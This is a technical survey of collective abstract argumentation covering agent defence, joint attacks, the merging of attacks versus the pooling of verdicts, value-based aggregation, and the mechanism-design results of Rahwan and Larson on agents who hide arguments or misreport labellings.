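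Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every game had a stable set, but Lucas later constructed a ten-player game without one. Dung proposes preferred extensions as an alternative solution, since every argumentation framework has at least one.

The players in these games put forward no arguments, and they cannot disagree about the attacks, because V determines which imputation dominates which. The framework does not record which coalition is behind an attack, so the arrow from (1, 1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) would look the same if other players wanted to leave.

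### Who may defend an argument

Arisaka, Satoh and van der Torre assign arguments to agents in *Anything You Say May Be Used Against You* (2017), a model of a trial. The accused, prosecutors, witnesses, lawyers and experts have partial knowledge of one another's arguments and attacks. Each decides which of her own arguments to accept and which to bring before the court. The arguments that the judge accepts depend on a game-theoretic equilibrium among the parties, in which none would gain by changing her choices alone.

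Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Principle-based Analysis of Abstract Agent Argumentation Semantics*, use a simpler model. They add only a set of agents and a record of who holds which argument to Dung's framework. An argument may have one holder, several or none, and there is a single attack relation for everyone. Yu, Li and van der Torre (2026), in *Agent defense in abstract argumentation*, extend this work and correct some of its results. Both papers replace Dung's notion of defence with two stricter ones:

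- **Individual defence:** one of the argument's holders can answer every attack on it with accepted arguments of her own.
- **Collective defence:** for every attack on the argument, at least one of its holders can answer with an accepted argument of her own.

The definitions of admissible, complete, grounded and preferred sets then carry over, with the new kind of defence in place of the old one. The difference between the two kinds shows in an example about dinner:

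| Argument | Held by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a, for having meat | Alice and Bob | nothing |
| b1, against having meat | Cayrol | a |
| b2, for having fish instead | Cayrol | a |
| c1 | Alice | b1 |
| c2 | Bob | b2 |

Nothing attacks c1 or c2, so the group accepts both. Alice can answer b1 with c1 but cannot answer b2, while Bob can answer b2 but not b1. Neither can defend a without the other, so under individual defence the only complete extension is {c1, c2} and the group does not accept a. Under collective defence, Alice answers b1 and Bob answers b2, so the only complete extension is {a, c1, c2}. If Alice also adopted c2, she could defend a by herself, and the group would accept it under both definitions.

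Collective defence gives the same result as Dung's semantics here, but it is stricter in general because only the holders of an argument may defend it. Suppose Alice alone holds a, an argument for meat. Bob holds b, an argument for fish that attacks a, and Cayrol holds c, an argument against fish that attacks b. Dung's semantics accepts a and c. Under both kinds of agent defence, the only complete extension is {c}, because Cayrol cannot defend a without holding it and Alice holds no argument that attacks b.

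Logicians call c's defence of a reinstatement, and some, including Horty, doubt that it should always succeed. Yu and colleagues regard agent defence as a middle way, since it allows reinstatement only when the defenders come from the right agents. This suits a contest in which each party has to make her own case, but it is less suitable for a group looking for the best answer, because b still keeps a out even though the group accepts c, which defeats b, and accepts no argument against a.

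The result also depends on what counts as one agent. Alice's and Cayrol's arguments do not attack each other. If Alice and Cayrol were partners in a firm and the framework treated the firm as a single agent, c would defend a. Two groups with the same arguments and attacks can therefore reach different verdicts because one lists its members separately.

Adding agents to a framework does not change its stable extensions, because their definition does not involve defence. In the three-person example, {a, c} is conflict-free and attacks b, so it is stable, although a lacks an agent defence. (The 2021 paper reported that this example had no stable extension.) Dung's theorem that every stable extension is preferred therefore does not hold for agent defence.

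*Numerical Abstract Persuasion Argumentation for Expressing Concurrent Multi-Agent Negotiations* (2020) has each agent evaluate only her own arguments, under a semantics she chooses. She must defend the arguments she accepts against every attack without help from other agents, as under individual defence. This produces a separate verdict for each agent, which the group must then combine.

### Counting holders and removing unknown attacks

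Yu and colleagues compare agent defence with semantics that use the agents to change the attacks and then apply Dung's definitions. One family prefers an argument to another if it has more holders. Unlike the vote-based strengths of Leite and Martins, this method has no votes against an argument. It also needs a rule for attacks on a preferred argument. Suppose that a attacks b, that Alice holds both and that Bob holds only b. There are four ways to treat the attack:

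| Treatment of an attack on a preferred argument | Attacks that remain | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | none | {a, b} |
| Reverse it | b→a | {b} |
| Delete it only if the attack is mutual | a→b | {a} |
| Keep it, and add the reverse if it is missing | a→b, b→a | {a} and {b} |

A second family gives each agent a framework in which she prefers the arguments she holds to those she does not. Alice holds both a and b, so she keeps the attack from a to b. Bob prefers b to a, so under the first treatment his framework has no attacks. As before, the group can either merge the frameworks or pool the verdicts. It can take the union of the two frameworks, where only a is accepted, or evaluate them separately and collect the extensions, {a} and {a, b}.

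A third family filters the framework. One filter removes arguments that no agent holds. Another removes an attack unless some agent holds both the attacker and its target, because agents who have not talked to one another may not know that their arguments conflict. If Alice holds only a and Bob holds only b, this filter deletes a→b and the group accepts both arguments. Yu and colleagues suggest it for checking whether each agent's own arguments are coherent before the agents interact. It would be risky as a rule for joint decisions, because the attack reappears once Alice and Bob share their arguments.

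### How the semantics compare

The 2021 paper tested 52 semantics against 17 principles, and the 2026 version adds the 16 semantics that collect each agent's extensions. The table gives the 2026 results for four principles. A "yes" means the principle holds for the complete, grounded and preferred semantics.

| Method | Accepted arguments do not conflict | Accepted arguments have a defence in Dung's sense | Arguments that cannot reach an argument through attacks do not affect it | The framework can be solved part by part |
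|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung's semantics, ignoring agents | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Individual or collective defence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Holder count, delete attacks | no | no | yes | no |
| Holder count, reverse attacks | yes | no | no | no |
| Holder count, delete only mutual attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Holder count, add reverse attacks | yes | grounded only | no | no |
| Remove arguments without holders | yes | no | yes | yes |
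| Remove attacks without a common holder | no | no | yes | no |

Only one method that uses the agents satisfies all four principles. It deletes an attack on a preferred argument only when the attack is mutual. When two arguments attack each other, the one with more holders wins, but a one-way attack from a single agent succeeds even against an argument that a hundred agents hold. A group that wants popularity to outweigh a one-way attack has to give up at least one of the four principles.

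Programs save time by solving a framework part by part. They divide it into components that contain its cycles, start with those that nothing outside attacks, and pass the results on. Under agent defence, this method gives the wrong answer in the three-person example. It accepts c and deletes b because c defeats it, which leaves a with no attackers. But b still counts against a, because Alice cannot answer b.

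In 2021, Yu and colleagues reported that an adapted method worked for agent defence. The 2026 paper gives counterexamples in which an accepted argument defeats another in a later component, so the method deletes the defeated argument. That argument's targets still need a defence from their own holders, but the method no longer checks for one. The grounded extension is still easy to compute, since the usual round-by-round procedure works with either kind of agent defence.

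Other principles concern the agents directly. All the semantics treat the agents alike. If two agents hold the same arguments, removing one of them affects only the methods that count how many agents hold each argument. None of the semantics guarantees that some extension will contain all of an agent's arguments, even if those arguments do not conflict with one another.

### Attacks that need several arguments

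An objection sometimes depends on several arguments at once. Nielsen and Parsons, in *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation* (2006), give the example of Joe, who has supposedly hammered a nail into Jack's antique coffee table. One argument is that Joe did not do it because he has no arms. The arguments "Joe does not like Jack" and "there is a nail in Jack's coffee table" together count against this, but neither does alone.

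One could add a new argument that joins the two arguments with "and". Nielsen and Parsons object that some other argument might then defeat "Joe does not like Jack" without defeating the combined argument, which makes no sense. They instead let a non-empty set of arguments attack a single argument. A set defends an argument if it attacks at least one member of every set that attacks the argument. Dung's other definitions stay the same, and his results about the extensions carry over.

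*Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework (Preliminary Report)* (2016) has an example with five arguments. Argument a attacks c, c attacks d, e attacks a, b attacks both a and itself, and b and d jointly attack e. The set {c, e} is admissible. Argument e defeats a, the only attacker of c, and c defeats d, which disables the joint attack on e even though nothing has defeated b. The set is not stable, because it does not attack b.

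Joint attacks change how one solves a framework in parts, a subject that *Rediscovering Argumentation Principles Utilizing Collective Attacks* (2022) and Berthold, Blümel and colleagues (2026), in *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports*, both take up. Suppose x and y jointly attack z, and x belongs to the part that the group settles first. The procedure that Berthold and colleagues build on distinguishes three cases:

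- If the first part accepts x, the attack becomes y→z.
- If the first part defeats x, the attack disappears.
- If the first part leaves x undecided, the attack becomes a joint attack by y and z on z. The group then cannot accept z unless something defeats y.

Berthold and colleagues also allow several arguments to jointly support another deductively, so that a group that accepts all of them must also accept the argument they support. This can leave a framework without any complete extension, which never happens in Dung's theory. In their example, a and b jointly support c, f attacks c, d and e jointly attack f, and c attacks d. Nothing attacks a or b, so a complete extension would have to contain both, and therefore c as well. Defending c against f requires accepting both d and e, but c attacks d. The sets {a} and {b} are each admissible, so two agents could each hold a defensible position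 that the group cannot combine.

### Joint attacks and joint action

Neither version of these frameworks contains agents, and a joint attack by arguments is different from joint action by the people who hold them. Consider a patient who may need a drug:

- x: the patient takes blood thinners.
- y: the drug is dangerous for people who take blood thinners.
- z: the drug is a suitable treatment for this patient.

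The arguments x and y attack z together, and neither attacks it alone. A single doctor who knows both facts can make this joint attack by herself. In the dinner example, Alice and Bob act together to defend a, but each of their attacks consists of a single argument.

Now suppose that the family doctor holds only x and the pharmacist holds only y. The attack needs an argument from each, but they still need not cooperate. It succeeds if both arguments reach a common board, even for unrelated reasons, and the doctor and the pharmacist need not share a goal or know of each other.

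The difference matters when the framework restricts who may defend an argument. Let w be the argument that the patient needs surgery because no drug suits her, and let z attack w. The doctor and the pharmacist both hold w. In the framework of Nielsen and Parsons, x and y together defeat z, so the group accepts w. Yu and colleagues define agent defence only for attacks by single arguments. If we apply their definitions unchanged to joint attacks, even collective defence fails. Collective defence lets the holders of w divide the attackers among themselves, but one holder must be able to answer z with her own arguments, and neither the doctor nor the pharmacist holds both x and y. To accept w, the group would need a rule that lets holders pool their arguments against a single attacker.

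Split knowledge also makes joint attacks easy to miss. The merging method of Coste-Marquis and colleagues combines attacks that at least one agent knows. Here neither the doctor nor the pharmacist sees an objection to the drug, so if they submit only the attacks they know, any rule that keeps only submitted attacks will omit the attack on z. A partial framework could at least mark that attack as unknown, but the group can reject z only once someone considers x and y together and sees that they jointly attack it.

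### Attacks on sets of arguments

An attack can also target several arguments together. Nielsen and Parsons give the example "Joe loves all animals", which is compatible with either "Joe does not like Jack" or "Jack is a rabbit", but not with both. They claim that a framework never needs such attacks, because one can move all but one of the targets to the attacking side. In the example, "Joe loves all animals" and "Jack is a rabbit" would then jointly attack "Joe does not like Jack".

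This translation forces a choice that the original attack leaves open. Nothing attacks l or r, so the group accepts both and rejects d. If l and d jointly attack r instead, the group accepts l and d and rejects r. When different agents hold d and r, whoever writes down the framework decides whose argument is rejected. Including both joint attacks avoids this bias. The framework then has two preferred extensions, {l, r} and {l, d}, and its grounded extension contains only l.

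Alexander Bochman studied attacks between sets in a 2002 report that has the same title as the survey, *Collective argumentation*. He wanted to represent logic programs whose rules can conclude "p or q" without settling which of the two is true. In his theory, any finite set of arguments can attack any other, and an attack still holds when arguments are added to either set. He calls moving targets to the attacking side Importation, and proves that it never changes which sets are stable. In the example about Joe, Bochman's theory gives the stable sets {l, r} and {l, d}, the same two that result from including both joint attacks.

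Bochman concludes that Importation is suitable only for stable sets. In its general form, it allows all the targets of an attack to move, which leaves an attack on the empty set. Importation therefore turns a self-attack into an attack on the empty set. Because an attack still holds when targets are added, the self-attacking argument then attacks everything, and every admissible set would have to answer it. Nielsen and Parsons always leave one target in place, so their translation does not have this consequence.

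Bochman also considers what he calls positive attacks, in which one side temporarily accepts the other's arguments in order to refute them. Suppose α attacks both itself and β. In Dung's theory, the group can accept neither argument, because α attacks itself and β does not attack α. With positive attacks, the defender of β can point out that α refutes itself, so {β} becomes the only extension. Agent defence would not allow this reply unless the defender of β also held α.

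## Combining values, attacks or verdicts

The approaches differ first in what they combine. Merging combines the members' attacks and then derives a verdict, while pooling lets each member reach a verdict and combines those. In the three-agent cycle, both results had an obvious defect. The two routes can also give two sound results that contradict each other, as in an example from *Collective argumentation*:

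| | Attacks | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a→b, b→c | a, c |
| Agent 2 | c→b, b→a | a, c |
| Agent 3 | b→a, b→c | b |
| Majority vote on attacks | b→a, b→c | b |
| Majority vote on verdicts | none | a, c |

Two of the three agents reject b, agent 1 because it thinks a defeats b and agent 2 because it thinks c does. Each of these attacks has only one supporter, so merging drops both and b survives. The example has the form of the discursive dilemma, with the attacks as the conditions and the verdict on b as the conclusion. Neither the merged result nor the majority verdict contains a conflict or an undefended argument, and each is the verdict of at least one agent, so the group cannot choose between them on grounds of consistency.

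### When the two routes agree

Bodanza and Auday asked when the order of the two steps makes no difference, which they call the commutation problem. The conditions they found are narrow. The group may debate at most three arguments, must have an odd number of members and must decide by absolute majority. No argument may attack itself, and no two may attack each other. The members must agree on which pairs of arguments conflict, and on which argument attacks the other in at least one of those pairs.

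The example meets every condition except the last. If all three agents held b→a, they could disagree only about b and c. Those who thought b attacks c would accept b, and the others would accept a and c, so the votes on the attack and on the verdict would divide the group in the same way.

The list needs one addition because it still allows a member's framework to contain a cycle. Suppose everyone agrees that a attacks b (a→b). Agent 1 also holds c→a and c→b, and accepts c. Agent 2 holds c→a and b→c, which form a cycle with a→b, and accepts nothing. Agent 3 holds a→c and c→b, and accepts a. Merging by majority keeps c→a and c→b, so the group accepts c. In a vote on verdicts, c fails because only agent 1 accepts it.

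Auday showed that merging attacks and pooling verdicts can give different results if the group requires unanimity, even with two agents, two arguments and no cycles in either agent's framework. Suppose agent 1 holds a→b and agent 2 holds b→a. Neither attack has unanimous support, so merging leaves no attacks and the group accepts both arguments. But agent 1 accepts only a and agent 2 accepts only b, so if the group pools their verdicts, it accepts neither. A high quota for attacks leads the group to accept more arguments, while a high quota for verdicts leads it to accept fewer.

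Auday extended this result to quota rules and to rules that require agreement only from a chosen subgroup. Simple arithmetic shows why majority voting can be an exception. Suppose k of n agents think a attacks b, the quota is q, and no agent thinks a and b attack each other. Merging rejects b if k is at least q. Pooling rejects b if fewer than q agents accept it, which means k is at least n − q + 1. The two thresholds are equal only if q = (n + 1)/2, a simple majority in a group with an odd number of members.

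Auday also has a positive result for agents who replace their attacks with "revealed" ones that yield the same extension. If the original frameworks have no cycles, the grounded extension of the union of the revealed attacks contains exactly the arguments that every agent accepts. To see why in a simple case, suppose each agent's revealed attacks run from every argument she accepts to every argument she rejects. An argument that everyone accepts then has no attackers, and it attacks every argument that anyone rejects. If the agents accept no argument in common, every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. But revealed attacks of this kind contain no more information than the verdicts, so merging attacks gives the same result as combining verdicts only because it has lost the reasons it was meant to use.

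### The case for each route

The best case for merging is a group whose members each know only some of the relevant facts. Suppose two organisers are deciding whether to hold a party outdoors. The first knows that rain is forecast but thinks that the tent will keep the guests dry. The second has not seen the forecast but knows that the tent is torn. Both favour an outdoor party, so any vote on verdicts approves it. Neither disputes any of the attacks, so merging puts them in one chain. The torn tent defeats the argument that the guests will stay dry, which leaves the forecast as an undefeated argument against an outdoor party, and the group moves the party indoors. Coste-Marquis and colleagues defend such reversals by arguing that the members had accepted the argument "for bad reasons", such as not knowing what counts against it.

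*Collective argumentation* objects that voting on extensions can select arguments that no agent accepts. Its example shows the opposite, because no vote on extensions could select c, which no agent accepted, although the agents' pooled knowledge defends it. A vote accepts an argument only if somebody voted for it, unless the group draws further conclusions from the result, as the super-credulous operator does. A vote can, however, select a combination of arguments that no agent accepts, such as {A, B, C} in the three-agent cycle.

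Delobelle and colleagues argue for pooling when groups of experts need to combine only their conclusions. In their example, five agents all accept b although c attacks it. Two of them think that a1 defeats c, and the other three each think that a different argument does. No attack on c has a majority, so a majority vote on attacks would reverse the shared verdict, as with the three objections to b earlier. Their merging operator keeps the verdict and, among the frameworks that yield it, selects the one closest to the agents' frameworks, which is the one with a1→c.

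The group thus gets a decision that everyone supports, but three of the five members deny the group's reason for it. This matters little if they only have to act together, but more if the reason will guide later decisions, because members who agreed on b may disagree about what a1 implies elsewhere.

The 2017 survey found only a few discussions of which route is more rational or fair, and left the question to future philosophical work.

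### Combining the values behind the attacks

There is a level below the attacks if the agents disagree about them because they care about different things. In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced, an attack fails for an agent who ranks the target's value higher. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, by Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, compares combining the rankings with combining the attacks that survive them. Their example is a debate about diesel cars:

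- A: the city should ban diesel cars (environment).
- B: artisans need protection and cannot afford to replace their cars (fairness).
- C: the city can subsidise electric cars for artisans (fairness).
- D: electric cars need too many new charging stations (infrastructure).
- E: the city can build charging stations (infrastructure).
- F: the city cannot afford any additional costs (economy).
- G: health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it takes (environment).

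B and D attack A, C attacks B, E attacks D, F attacks both C and E, and F and G attack each other. Three experts agree on these attacks but rank the values differently. The Borda rule can combine their rankings by giving a value one point each time an expert ranks another value below it. The economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2.

| | Ranking of values | Accepted arguments | Ban? |
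|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | B, D, F | no |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | A, B, D, F | yes |
| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | A, C, E, G | yes |
| Borda rule on values | economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | B, D, F | no |
| Majority vote on attacks | – | B, D, F | no |
| Majority vote on verdicts | – | A, B, D, F | yes |

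Combining the values gives the same attacks as a majority vote on attacks. Both methods reject the ban, although two of the three experts support it. Expert 2 supports it because she ranks the environment above the artisans' interests. Expert 3 ranks fairness first and supports the ban only because subsidies would protect the artisans. A majority thinks the artisans' objection counts against the ban, and a different majority thinks the city cannot afford the subsidies.

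However, majority voting on attacks can produce a result that no ranking of the values justifies, as in the earlier example of three agents who each kept a different attack from a three-cycle. Lisowski and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to prove that this problem is general. They take three arguments with three different values, all attacking one another. Each ranking of the values leaves a different set of attacks, so the attacks that remain determine the ranking. A rule that combines these sets and always returns one that some ranking justifies therefore also combines rankings. By Arrow's theorem, such a rule must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimity and decides each attack independently.

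### Rankings that the attacks do not reveal

Combining values directly avoids this problem, since the result always corresponds to a ranking of values. But it requires more information, and the outcome can depend on opinions that don't affect any member's own view of the debate. In the diesel example, arguments about fairness and arguments about infrastructure never attack each other. Expert 2 could therefore swap these two values, her third and fourth, without changing which attacks she keeps or which arguments she accepts. Under the Borda rule, however, the swap would lower fairness to 4 points, tying it with the environment. The tie-breaking order that Lisowski and colleagues use then ranks the environment above fairness, so the artisans' objection fails and the group accepts the ban.

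They prove that a rule for combining rankings avoids this effect in all debates only if it decides each pair of values independently. By Arrow's theorem, if there are three or more values, any such rule that also respects unanimity must be a dictatorship. The effect cannot occur if there are only two values, or if every pair of values is linked by an attack between arguments that promote them. The diesel debate links five of its six pairs, so adding one attack between a fairness argument and an infrastructure argument would prevent the reversal.

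Lisowski and colleagues also propose a compromise for agents who reveal their attacks but not their values. The group fixes the underlying framework and the value of each argument, finds a ranking of values that explains each agent's attacks, combines these rankings and applies the combined ranking to the framework. The outcome can always be justified in terms of values, and the method is anonymous, unanimous or independent whenever the rule for combining rankings is. When several rankings explain an agent's attacks, the method has to select one. Fixing this selection in advance makes the outcome well defined, but in the diesel debate the ranking selected for expert 2 would decide whether the city bans the cars, so it would be better to ask her.

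### When values can explain a disagreement

A group should combine its members' values only if the members disagree because their values differ. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) show how to test for this in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. They call a profile rationalisable if one master framework, one assignment of values to arguments and a ranking of those values for each agent can produce every agent's attacks.

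With no limit on the number of values, the test is quick. The master framework can contain just the attacks that at least one agent holds, and each argument can have its own value. If an agent knows both arguments in a master attack but leaves the attack out, she must rank the target's value above the attacker's. Her omissions are then explicable if they meet two conditions:

1. The attacks she leaves out do not form a cycle, because no ranking can go round in a circle.
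2. She does not keep an attack from x to y when a chain of omitted attacks leads from x to y, because the chain would place y above x and cancel the attack.

The agents in the first example of this section pass. In the master framework, a and b attack each other, and so do b and c. Agent 1 ranks the values of the arguments in the order a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them c, b, a, and agent 3 puts b first. Majorities rank b above a and b above c, so the group accepts b when the values are combined, as it did under merging. On this reading, b is a compromise that everyone ranks first or second, whereas the majority verdict accepts the two extremes, a and c. The three-agent cycle passes too, but its rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which produce the Condorcet paradox again. The Borda rule gives all three values the same score, so the tie-breaking rule decides what the group accepts.

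A profile fails the test if, for example, one agent thinks that A attacks B, a second thinks that B attacks A, and a third sees no attack either way. The third would have to rank each argument's value above the other's. Airiau and colleagues suggest that a debating platform could detect such cases as they arise and ask the third agent whether she really sees no conflict. If a profile passes, they suggest combining the inferred rankings, for instance with Kemeny's rule. If it fails, the agents may be reading the arguments differently or disagreeing about which values are involved, and the group needs another method.

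Passing the test is weak evidence that values are the cause, because if every argument can have its own value, almost any pattern of omissions without cycles can be explained. Limiting the number of values makes the test stricter but harder to compute. With a limit of three or more, the problem is NP-complete if agents may know different arguments. Airiau and colleagues prove this by a reduction from graph colouring, the problem of giving each point of a graph one of a limited number of colours so that linked points have different colours. Two arguments that conflict in the master framework need different values if an agent sees no attack between them, just as linked points need different colours.

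### What a group would need to find out

Whether a group should combine values, attacks or verdicts depends on facts that its frameworks do not contain, such as why a member leaves out an attack. She may think that the two arguments are compatible, or she may see the conflict but consider the target more important. The group could ask its members. If most leave out attacks because they consider the targets more important, the group should combine their values. If most do so because they see no conflict, the members disagree about how the arguments bear on one another, and merging the frameworks preserves that disagreement.

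It also matters why members leave out some arguments. In the six-argument example that Coste-Marquis and colleagues used to motivate merging, two values are enough to explain the three agents' frameworks if the agents omit only arguments they have not heard of, but five are needed if they omit arguments because they refuse to discuss the values involved. Members can share missing information before they vote, but those who avoid a subject may not want the group to add the omitted arguments for them.

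If there is a fact of the matter, the group would want to know how reliably its members judge single attacks. Suppose a and c each conflict with b, as in the first example, and three members independently judge the direction of each attack correctly 70% of the time. If b in fact defeats both, a member accepts b only when she judges both attacks correctly, which happens 49% of the time. A majority vote on verdicts is also right 49% of the time, while merging the attacks is right 61% of the time. If instead a defeats b and b defeats c, a member can reject b for the wrong reason and still be right. The vote on verdicts then correctly rejects b 89% of the time, against 83% for merging. With more members, merging approaches certainty in both cases, while voting on verdicts gets worse in the first. These figures assume that the members' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they all learned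 about the subject from the same source.

Often only the agents' verdicts are recorded. Airiau and colleagues consider three agents who, given the arguments A, B and C, accept {A}, {A, C} and {A, B} respectively. Even if mutual attacks are ruled out, three frameworks could explain the first agent's verdict and five could explain each of the others', which makes 75 possible profiles of frameworks. Requiring the profile to be rationalisable excludes some of them.

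Tremblay and Abi-Zeid studied a hydroelectric project in Québec, where a committee had accepted 5 of 20 arguments that promoted seven values. To reconstruct the committee's reasoning, they tested 18 candidate frameworks with possible rankings of the values and checked how often the recommended decision matched the real one. They had to rely on their own judgment to choose the 18. If the committee had recorded its members' rankings and the attacks they accepted, the researchers could have compared all three levels (values, attacks and verdicts) directly.

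## Hiding arguments and misreporting opinions

The methods described so far mostly assume that agents honestly report what they know and believe. Agents who want a particular result may not, and the methods differ in how well they work when agents act strategically. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, addresses this problem by looking for rules under which agents who each do what is best for themselves still produce the outcome the designer wants.

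### Hiding an argument

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied this idea to Dung's frameworks. In their model, each agent privately knows some of the arguments, and everyone agrees on which arguments attack which. The agents reveal arguments at the same time, and the group accepts the grounded extension of the resulting framework. Each agent wants the group to accept as many of her own arguments as possible. She can hide arguments she knows, but she cannot invent new ones, because an outside verifier would catch her.

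The arguments in their example have no content, but they could come from a dispute over a building site:

| Argument | Holder | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a1: the city updated its flood map last month | Developer | a2 |
| a2: the flood map is out of date | Neighbour | a3 |
| a3: the flood map puts the site in a danger zone | Engineer | a4, a5 |
| a4: the city should allow flats on the site | Developer | nothing |
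| a5: the city should allow shops on the site | Developer | nothing |

If everyone reveals all their arguments, a1 defeats a2, so the group accepts a3, which defeats a4 and a5. The group then accepts only one of the developer's three arguments. If she hides a1, a2 defeats a3, and the group accepts both a4 and a5. The neighbour has made an honest mistake, and the developer benefits by not correcting it.

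A rule is strategy-proof if every agent does at least as well by telling the truth as by any other strategy, whatever the others do. The grounded rule is not strategy-proof in this example, but Rahwan and Larson prove that it is strategy-proof when no agent's arguments attack one another directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps, such as a1→a2→a3→a4.

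The dispute game helps explain the theorem. If the group accepts an argument x, a proponent has a winning strategy for it. A new argument can break this strategy only by attacking one of the proponent's moves. Each of these moves is an even number of steps from x, so the new argument is an odd number of steps from x and attacks it directly or indirectly. If an agent's own arguments never attack one another directly or indirectly, revealing one more cannot make the group stop accepting any of hers that it already accepts.

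The condition is restrictive. In a chain of six arguments in which each attacks the next, an agent meets it only if her arguments are all at odd positions or all at even ones. An agent who knows two arguments at random has a 40% chance of meeting it, and one who knows three has a 10% chance. An agent who knows an objection to one of her own arguments never meets it. The theorem therefore covers partisans who know only their own side, but not the well-informed members whose knowledge the group most needs.

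Rahwan and Larson also claim that the condition is necessary, but their proof uses only the example above, which shows that some frameworks without the condition are open to manipulation, not that all of them are. Suppose the developer also knows that the builders will raise the site above flood level, which defeats a3. Her other arguments are then safe whatever anyone reveals, so she gains nothing by hiding a1, even though a1 still indirectly attacks a4 and a5. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé give a similar example in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*.

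### Wanting one argument and inventing others

Judging outcomes by how many of one's own arguments are accepted suits politicians who lose face whenever one of their arguments fails. Rahwan and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that each agent cares about a single focal argument and uses the others only to support it. The grounded rule is then strategy-proof if none of an agent's arguments directly or indirectly attacks her focal one, even if her other arguments conflict with one another. A developer who cared only about a4 would still hide a1.

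They also show that a framework is strategy-proof for such agents if and only if, whatever the others reveal, an agent who can't get her focal argument accepted by revealing all her arguments can't do so by hiding some of them either. This nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness for these agents, so it does not make a framework easier to check.

Without a verifier, agents can also invent arguments. Rahwan and colleagues prove that the grounded rule remains strategy-proof if, in addition, each agent knows every argument that directly or indirectly defends her focal argument. In the chain a→b→c→d, this holds if one party wants d and knows exactly b and d, while the other wants c and knows exactly a and c. In a larger group, members usually know only parts of a case. For example, the developer does not hold a2, so if the neighbour kept quiet, the developer could gain by claiming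 that the map was out of date.

### What an argument is worth

An agent deciding what to reveal seldom knows what the others will say. *Collective argumentation* describes a model by Bonzon, Maudet and Moretti that measures how much an argument is worth to such an agent. The agent assigns numbers to the arguments according to her goals, and the model computes each argument's Shapley value. In cooperative game theory, this is the average amount a player adds by joining a team, over every order in which the players could join.

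As a simple illustration, leave out a5 and let a debate be worth 1 to the developer if the group accepts a4, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of the four arguments are then:

| a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3/12 | 1/12 | −5/12 | 7/12 |

The argument a1 changes the outcome only if it is added last, after a2, a3 and a4, in which case the developer loses her case. This happens in a quarter of all orders, so the value of a1 for her is −1/4. The neighbour's argument a2 has a positive value for the developer, although she does not hold it.

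These averages are useful to an agent who knows nothing about her opponents. If the developer knows that the engineer will raise a3 and the neighbour will raise a2, she loses the full 1 by revealing a1. If she knows that the neighbour will stay silent, she loses nothing by revealing it.

### Outcomes that leave everyone worse off

Even if everyone is honest, the grounded extension may disappoint the whole group. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for some agent and at least as good for all the others. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Pareto Optimality in Abstract Argumentation*, show that whether an outcome is Pareto optimal depends on what the agents want:

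| What every agent wants | Pareto optimal outcomes |
|---|---|
| As many of her arguments accepted as possible | Always preferred extensions |
| As few of her arguments rejected as possible | Exactly the grounded extension |
| As few of her arguments undecided as possible | Always semi-stable extensions |
| All of her arguments accepted, or nothing | Include at least one preferred extension |
| As many of the others' arguments rejected as possible | Always preferred extensions |

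In the Nixon diamond, suppose two agents each hold one argument. The grounded extension contains neither. If each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, accepting either argument benefits its holder without harming the other agent. If each agent wants as few of its own arguments rejected as possible, accepting either one harms the other agent, so the group does best to accept neither.

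A preferred extension may also not be Pareto optimal. In one of Rahwan and Larson's examples, two agents each get one argument accepted under either of two preferred extensions, while a third gets her argument accepted under only one of them.

A group that uses preferred extensions also has to choose among them. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, point out that no deterministic rule can make this choice in the Nixon diamond while treating all agents equally and all arguments equally. A random choice is fair, but it gives agents new reasons to hide arguments. A shortened version of their example has six arguments. One agent holds b and f and wants f accepted, and four others hold d, e, g and h. Argument b attacks d, and d attacks g. In addition, g and h attack each other, as do h and f, and f and e.

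If all agents reveal all their arguments, the preferred extensions are {b, f, g}, {b, e, g} and {b, e, h}, so a uniform random choice includes f with probability 1/3. If the agent hides b, the preferred extensions are {d, f} and {d, e, h}, and the probability rises to 1/2. Every chain of attacks from b to f has an even number of steps, so b does not attack f, even indirectly. But b defends g by defeating d, which creates an additional extension without f.

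Pan and colleagues prove that an agent has no reason to hide arguments if no path connects her focal argument to any of her others, even when the direction of the attacks is ignored. Her other arguments are then irrelevant to her goal, so the theorem does not cover agents whose other arguments bear on the focal one. A group whose members want their arguments accepted thus faces a trade-off, because the grounded extension is harder to manipulate but may leave out arguments that the group could accept without making anyone worse off.

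### Lying about verdicts

When agents pool labellings of a shared framework, they have no arguments to hide, but they can misreport their opinions. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy-Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation*, Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2017) extend a 2011 paper by Caminada, Pigozzi and Podlaszewski on this problem. They study the three operators whose results never contradict a submitted labelling. They assume that an agent likes her own labelling best and prefers group labellings that differ from it on fewer arguments. In another version, an agent prefers one result to another only if the first differs from her labelling on a subset of the arguments on which the second does.

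Under both measures, an agent can benefit by lying when the group uses the sceptical operator. In the example of the floating conclusion, agent 1 accepts a and d, agent 2 accepts b and d, and the group is undecided about all four arguments if both are honest. If agent 1 submits agent 2's labelling instead, the group accepts b and d. Agent 1 then differs from the group on two arguments rather than four, and agent 2 agrees with the group completely.

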